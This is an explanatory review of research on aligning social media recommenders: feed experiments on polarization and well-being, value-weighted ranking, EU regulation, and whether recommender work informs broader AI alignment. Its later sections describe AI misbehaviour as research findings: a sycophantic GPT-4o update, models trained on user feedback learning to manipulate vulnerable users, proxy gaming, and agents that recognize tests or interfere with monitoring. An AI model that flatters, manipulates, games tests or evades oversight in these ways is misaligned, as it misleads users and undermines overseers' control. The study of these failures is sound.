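The team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, argues that a platform could achieve more than the experiment did. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Less polarized people also share less polarizing material, so if a platform changed everyone's feed, the effect could spread from user to user. And if constructive posts reached more people, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write them.

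This is plausible but untested, because the experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand scattered people, which gave creators no reason to adapt. If a whole platform made the change, some creators might write better posts, while others might learn to add a personal story and a polite tone to the same attacks. Some of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps, which could eventually show how creators respond.

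### Why experiments on feeds disagree

Piccardi and colleagues ran the closest earlier experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to re-rank participants' X feeds, showing some people more posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and others fewer. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale after ten days. In another experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side on Facebook became about one point less polarized. The three results are similar in size, which makes it less likely that the Challenge's result is due to chance.

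During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran experiments that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. In papers published in 2023, they reported that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

The Meta experiments changed feeds quite differently from the Challenge. A chronological feed removes the engagement ranking without favouring any value, so a user who follows angry accounts will still see angry posts. Showing less from like-minded sources changes whose posts users see, but the other side's posts may be just as hostile. Piccardi and colleagues, like the Challenge team, selected posts partly for how the posts treat opponents. The Challenge team gives this as the reason for the different results, and it seems a good explanation, but the experiments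 also differed in platform, year and length. A large experiment could also miss an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration.

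Switching people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one didn't reverse the shift. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed built from those accounts preserves part of the algorithm's influence. The Meta experiments could have missed an effect for the same reason, since their participants had already used an algorithmic feed, perhaps for years.

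However, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. A feed can change people's opinions about inflation or a criminal investigation without changing how much they dislike the other party. A platform that tracked only affective polarization would miss these changes in opinion.

### Removing toxic posts can make people feel worse

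Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that hiding toxic content worsened users' mental health. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from randomly chosen members of a group of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points.

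To test whether any disruption to a feed would have this effect, the researchers hid a similar share of posts at random for some of the control group, whose mental health didn't change. The most likely explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people whose feeds lost toxic posts. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers than from big creators and organizations, since even a rude post can carry news about someone they know. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Most of the hidden political posts whose side was clear came from the user's own side, and users in Milli and colleagues' simulation had been content to keep that kind of hostility.

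The estimated loss of 0.15 standard deviations in well-being calls for some caution. It is larger than the 0.09 standard deviation improvement in Allcott and colleagues' deactivation experiment, and it would be surprising if hiding some rude posts affected well-being more than leaving Facebook entirely. With 664 participants, the plausible range is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.25. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved hostile posts down the feed for months without a measurable change in well-being, and its estimate is precise enough to make a loss of 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. However, the Challenge used a general well-being questionnaire, while the toxicity experiment used clinical symptom scales.

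Demoting toxic posts may therefore be safer than hiding them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or treating posts from peers more leniently than those from influencers and institutions. They don't argue for leaving abuse alone, because online hate can lead to violence against people who never see the post. Protecting the public can thus require a different feed from the one that best helps users connect.

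### Letting users choose the values

A platform could leave some of these choices to users. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed that ranks posts by the 19 basic values used in *Whose Values?*, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. If a user gives caring a weight of 1, power a weight of −1 and every other value a weight of 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets a total of 3.

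The researchers tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 participants compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves using sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed several recognized it about 62% of the time.

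These controls change the feed, unlike the fake sliders in the placebo experiments. But people who ask for several things at once have trouble telling whether they got them, which makes it hard to correct a bad setting. The experiments also didn't test whether people would be happier with such a feed, or would use the sliders without being paid.

The 47 participants who were free to move every slider created feeds whose order had almost no correlation with X's own. The original feeds were strongest on pleasure and novelty, while the new ones put much more weight on concern for other people. A slider marked "caring" is easy to turn up, so the settings may partly reflect how people like to see themselves, which is also a weakness of surveys.

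### What platforms stand to gain or lose

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review of ranking methods, notes that social media companies depend on capturing attention to sell advertising. Whether they voluntarily adopt a value-based feed therefore probably depends on how it affects the time people spend there. The Challenge team points to the increase on X as evidence that a platform can reduce polarization without losing engagement. They argue that at least some platforms can still do more for society without earning less.

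The results are less encouraging than this suggests. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is nearly 7%. For comparison, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% at first. The team's plan also listed total time across the three platforms as a primary outcome. That total fell by 0.19 minutes, or about 2%, though the drop is significant only at the 10% level.

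The increase in time spent on X may also be smaller than reported. On every platform, the published time effects for all five algorithms together are within a thousandth of a minute of those for the two bridging algorithms alone. The five-algorithm figures therefore seem to cover only those two, perhaps because the other three started later and the statistical model couldn't compare them with the control group in the same way. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives an increase of 0.13 minutes on X instead of 0.32. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

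The experiment changed all three platforms at once, so it can't show what would happen to a company that acted alone. Some of the extra time on X may have come from people who had grown bored with Facebook. If so, a platform that changed its feed alone could lose users to its rivals. X has the best case for trying a bridging feed, and could test one cheaply in its own experiment. Facebook would need another reason, such as a legal duty or a long-term gain in loyalty that the experiment was too short to detect.

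### What regulation can require

Stray et al. (2022) examine how the law might create such a duty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess certain risks every year, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and manipulation that affects public health, minors, civic debate or elections. These platforms must reduce the risks they find, changing their recommenders if necessary, and have an outside audit every year.

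Stray and colleagues consider this approach narrow in two ways. It covers only harms, so a platform has no duty to make people better informed or more connected. It also tends to take effect after a company has built its system, when changes are harder to make. They contrast it with design-stage rules, such as "privacy by design", and with a German law that sets requirements for content diversity. Even if a regulator had a good metric for a harm, it would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

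Another difficulty is that ranking effects are small. A yearly assessment without a large experiment is unlikely to detect an effect like the Challenge's, so a platform could honestly report that it found no harm.

Some of the law's terms are also hard to apply to real systems. Article 27 of the Act requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders. A large recommender can have billions of learned numbers and hundreds of interacting components that engineers keep adjusting. It isn't clear which of these count as main parameters, and most would mean nothing to a user. Stray and colleagues think a better rule might start from the controls that users need.

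The Act also requires an option that doesn't rely on profiling, which under EU law includes using a person's interests. A strict reading of this could rule out even a chronological feed of accounts the user follows, since choosing whom to follow reveals interests. Stray and colleagues suggest requiring an option that uses only explicit choices and ignores clicks and watch time. But Gauthier and colleagues' results show that an algorithm can influence whom people choose to follow, so explicit choices can also reflect the algorithm's influence.

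Several proposed laws use the term "amplification", but saying that a platform amplifies extreme posts requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is their share of all available posts, spammers could reduce the measured amplification by flooding the platform with more extreme posts. A chronological feed is a reasonable baseline for X, and Milli and colleagues used one, but it makes little sense for Netflix or Spotify. In the United States, laws against amplification would probably also face free speech challenges under the First Amendment.

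Stray and colleagues see more promise in public change logs, where a company would record the purpose of each change to its ranking, the data it had and the change's effects. They also think experiments on the platforms themselves may be the only reliable way to audit a recommender's effects on people. In the Challenge, outsiders ran such an experiment without a platform's cooperation, but they had to screen about 250,000 people, spend more than $400,000 on recruitment and exclude phones. A platform can randomize its own feeds far more cheaply. A rule giving independent researchers access to such experiments would probably reveal more than a list of main parameters.

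## Is aligning recommenders good practice for aligning other AI?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and values of the people it is meant to serve. Stray and colleagues borrow the term in the 2022 synthesis, but the journal version and the preprint's introduction and conclusion don't argue that work on recommenders would help align other kinds of AI.

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in 2019 that aligning recommenders is good practice for aligning other AI. They then helped write a 2021 paper that instead applies ideas from alignment research to recommenders. Alignment research could be useful for recommenders even if alignment researchers learn very little from recommenders, so the two claims need separate evidence.

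### Bringing alignment ideas into recommenders

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, define recommender alignment as making recommendations fit the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. (Vendrov and Nixon's employer withheld their names from earlier versions of the paper.) They looked at how companies had changed real recommenders to serve some value and found the same three phases each time. Clickbait shows how these work:

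1. **Identify.** Designers notice that misleading titles are drawing people into videos they soon abandon, and define "clickbait".
2. **Operationalize.** They find a way to detect it. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time. Facebook and Flipboard later trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than hand-made metrics.
3. **Adjust.** They add the amount of clickbait to the training objective, favour product changes that reduce it, or move individual items down the feed.

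The main weakness is that companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread. Fixing one can also cause another. A company that switches from counting clicks to counting time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each fix takes months if not years, and designers are most likely to notice the problems that affect them and their friends.

In the 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues propose four ways to improve alignment. The first is to develop standard measures of alignment for each kind of recommender, so that researchers can compare designs. The second is to involve stakeholders in the design, as was done for a service that matched donated food with volunteer drivers. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how the service should work. The third is interactive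 value learning, in which the system keeps learning from users what they want and treats any metric as a clue to its designers' intentions. The fourth is to rely on users' considered judgements. A platform could show people a summary of what they watched over the past month, give them time to think about it, and ask whether it matched their goals.

These are sensible responses to the weakness described, but apart from the food service, they were mostly untested as ways to run a recommender. They also provide no evidence about whether the lessons would carry over to other AI.

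### The case for practising on recommenders

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a May 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argue that aligning recommenders is good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. At the time, researchers often tested alignment ideas on small grid worlds and simulated robots. Vendrov and Nixon argue that because recommenders had billions of users, bad ideas tested on them would fail quickly and researchers would develop better intuitions. They add that early successes would attract money and people.

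This only helps if the problems are similar, and Vendrov and Nixon list several that they think overlap:

- **Adversarial pressure.** Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate feeds and search results, with far more resources than any company's own testers.
- **Learning from human feedback.** Good feedback is scarce, so both kinds of system need to learn a lot from a little of it. Recommenders offer feedback of varying quality from millions of people, about goals as complex as getting fit or seeing more of one's friends.
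- **Values stated in language.** People can convey more about what they want in words than in clicks, and they learn many of their own values from stories and moral claims.
- **Human factors.** Many alignment proposals depend on people's judgement, and recommender companies constantly experiment with ways to collect and combine judgements.

They guess that solving recommender alignment would solve 1–10% of AGI alignment, but can imagine worlds in which the figure is 0.1% or 90%. They combine this guess with an estimate that doubling all work on AI risk would reduce the risk by 1%, and get a reduction of 0.01–0.1%. Vendrov adds that he has "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

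Even if Vendrov and Nixon's numbers are right, their case is weaker than their post suggests. They put the loss from AI risk at 3 billion years of healthy life per year, so reducing that risk by 0.01–0.1% would save 300,000 to 3 million. They also estimate that users lose about 1 million healthy years per year directly to badly aligned recommenders. The benefit to AGI alignment, which they call their strongest argument, is therefore about as large as the direct benefit to users.

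Stray et al. also name three ways that aligning recommenders could backfire. People who come to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand too much power to other AI, even if the alignment methods stop working on more capable systems. A company could use the same control that reduces anger in a feed to increase it, or to bury criticism of itself. Partial alignment could also produce failures that are harder to see. For example, a feed that filters out upsetting posts might suppress justified anger about a genocide.

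### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment under the post that it gave almost no evidence that recommenders do serious harm. Two of its four sources were news articles, and a paper cited as evidence of harm to relationships was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. Without a clear problem to fix, he thought, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt. Vendrov accepted the criticism of the evidence, and a note added to the post in October 2021 credits it to Shah.

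Shah's other objection, made on his Alignment Forum page, is more damaging to the testbed argument. He wrote that the core of AI alignment is that the system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations its designers haven't seen. Recommenders don't do this, so he expected few lessons to carry over and thought anyone worried about AGI should work on it directly.

Vendrov quoted this passage in his reply under the original post and called it the real crux. He said that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal. In a follow-up comment, someone, evidently Shah, asked how he knew, and said that most such systems seemed to be repeating what had worked before, except possibly a few game-playing programs such as AlphaZero.

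Shah seems to have been right about the recommenders people were using, most of which don't plan beyond the next set of items. But a system that doesn't plan can still fail in instructive ways. Formal work on two kinds of failure, optimizing an incomplete proxy and changing the user, applies to both recommenders and other AI.

### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse an AI system whose objective omits some of what people care about. Their example is a content feed. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, so the feed's true value is the sum of its scores on all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squared scores at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximize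 only ad revenue and engagement quality.

The table follows one such feed from an invented starting point, assuming that no score can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because the feed began with too little revenue and engagement, and then falls below where it started.

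The first theorem explains the zeros. If the system settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits must be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could score higher by giving up a little more diversity and using the freed attention to raise revenue. Under the second theorem, the damage has no limit when the omitted qualities can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for an endless decline in any one quality.

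The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions limit the result. If the omitted qualities can't fall very far, optimizing the proxy may still leave people better off. In the example, a feed that starts with 3 on every score rises in true value from 12 to 14.1. The second theorem also excludes any case with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the reviewers also had doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

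For recommenders, the most doubtful assumption is probably that the values always compete. Stray and colleagues report that more diversity typically increases engagement, at least up to a point. Real platforms also use dozens of signals, set guardrails and change their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the proxy to fit current conditions can make the system beneficial again, even if it behaves as badly as the proxy allows. This supports practising on recommenders, since platforms have years of experience correcting proxies. But a correction that takes months is only good enough if the system does damage slowly, and a more capable optimizer may do it quickly.

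A proxy can also fail without leaving anything out, if it rewards a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an objective that rewards the goal but also gives a small reward for a step towards it. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal but must then wait about 1,000 turns before trying again, so it averages about 0.1 points a turn. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points a turn for standing just short of the goal, the agent does best by staying there forever. The paper calls this severe misalignment from a slight confusion. Rewarding time spent in an app might be a mistake of this kind, if that time was only a step towards being informed or entertained.

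### Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

A recommender can raise its score by finding better items for a user or by changing the user into somebody who is easier to please. To see why planning ahead matters, suppose a person with varied interests clicks on 50% of what a feed shows them, and a person who cares about a single topic clicks on 70%. Narrowing the first person's interests takes 20 items, and they click on only 40% of those. A recommender that optimizes one item at a time won't do it, because 40% is worse than 50%. But over 100 items, narrowing brings 8 clicks from the first 20 items and 56 from the other 80, for a total of 64 instead of 50. Narrowing gets more clicks whenever the system plans more than 30 items ahead. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the system has no concept of manipulation.

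*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses a safeguard that shortens the planning horizon until slow changes in the user no longer affect the score. In the example, any horizon under 30 items would work. But the same horizon would also stop a recommender from planning for things users want that take time, such as learning a language.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an alternative that keeps the long horizon. Before releasing a new recommender, designers train a model on past interactions to predict how it would change people's preferences. They define a set of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the system, and penalize the recommender for shifts outside that set. The method worked on simulated users. With real users, somebody would have to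 decide which changes are safe, and some changes that wouldn't happen without the system may be good, such as discovering a love of opera through a feed.

Most of the evidence that recommenders change preferences in this way comes from simulations. Stray and colleagues cite six, with different designs, in which a feedback loop pushed users towards narrower or more polarized tastes. They think the effect could be robust. But simulated users change as their programmers specify, so agreement between simulations may partly reflect shared assumptions.

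Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Researchers who tracked people's browsing from 2016 to 2019 found that far-right viewing on YouTube matched patterns elsewhere on the web, including on sites without recommenders. An experiment on Twitter found that its ranking reduced how much politically extreme material people saw. Audits with automated accounts have shown that engaging with a topic brings more of it, but they can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues did find that an algorithm changed people's political views and whom they followed, but it didn't test whether the algorithm performed better by making them more predictable. The incentive exists in theory, but nobody has shown that a deployed recommender acts on it.

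### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models offer a closer comparison to recommenders than Vendrov and Nixon could have known in 2019. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A feed that ranks posts by predicted survey responses works in much the same way, except that it picks from existing posts, while a chatbot writes its own answers.

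*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Vendrov co-wrote, puts engagement-based recommenders and RLHF in the same class because both rely on what people choose. The data look the same whether a choice comes from a lasting value or an addiction. The paper proposes representing people's reasons along with their choices, but this approach is still mostly theoretical.

A failure at OpenAI fits this diagnosis. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update had looked good in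 standard tests, and users in a live experiment had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Anyone who had worked on a feed would recognize the pattern: an approval signal that was easy to collect, a short test with good results, and a problem that the metrics didn't cover. This is good evidence that the two fields share a problem, but weaker evidence that practice in one helps the other, since years of experience with engagement metrics didn't prevent the mistake.

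Training on approval can also produce the kind of manipulation that researchers feared from recommenders. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into approving of them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hardly show this harm, and a platform that relies on average survey results could miss it in the same way. As with recommenders, though, the evidence comes from simulated users.

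### Agents that plan and recognize tests

In 2026, developers also build agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own, and some can tell when they are being tested. This undermines the argument from fast feedback. A ranking formula works the same way for users in an experiment as for everyone else, so a trial on 1% of users is a reasonable guide to how it will work for the rest. An agent that recognizes a test may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. More tests of the same kind would make its developers more confident without revealing that difference.

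Agents also have far more ways to go wrong. A recommender chooses from items that people have made and moderators have checked, and the company can reverse a bad change to the ranking. An agent with access to a company's computers can take actions that nobody listed in advance, including some that can't be undone, and it might interfere with the system that monitors it. Its work can also be hard to judge, because while most people can say whether a video was worth their time, few can check a large program for a hidden flaw.

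Shah's objection about planning is therefore stronger now than when he made it. His advice to work directly on the more capable systems is also easier to follow now. In 2019, recommenders were among the few AI systems with huge numbers of users. Chatbots now have huge numbers of users too, and a researcher who wants fast feedback on an alignment method can often get it from a language model.

Recommenders still seem useful for studying the human side of alignment: how to find out what people want on reflection, how to combine the wishes of groups that disagree, and how to get a company to accept a lower score on its preferred metric. Edelman and colleagues stress that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Feeds are probably the best-documented example. A user's wish for connection is translated into an engagement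 metric, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue.

None of this experience would help a developer detect an agent that conceals what it is doing. A team that has reduced clickbait by surveying users and adjusting weights has learned to fix a problem that users can see. If the team trusted the same methods to keep a capable agent safe, it would have what Vendrov and Nixon called false confidence.
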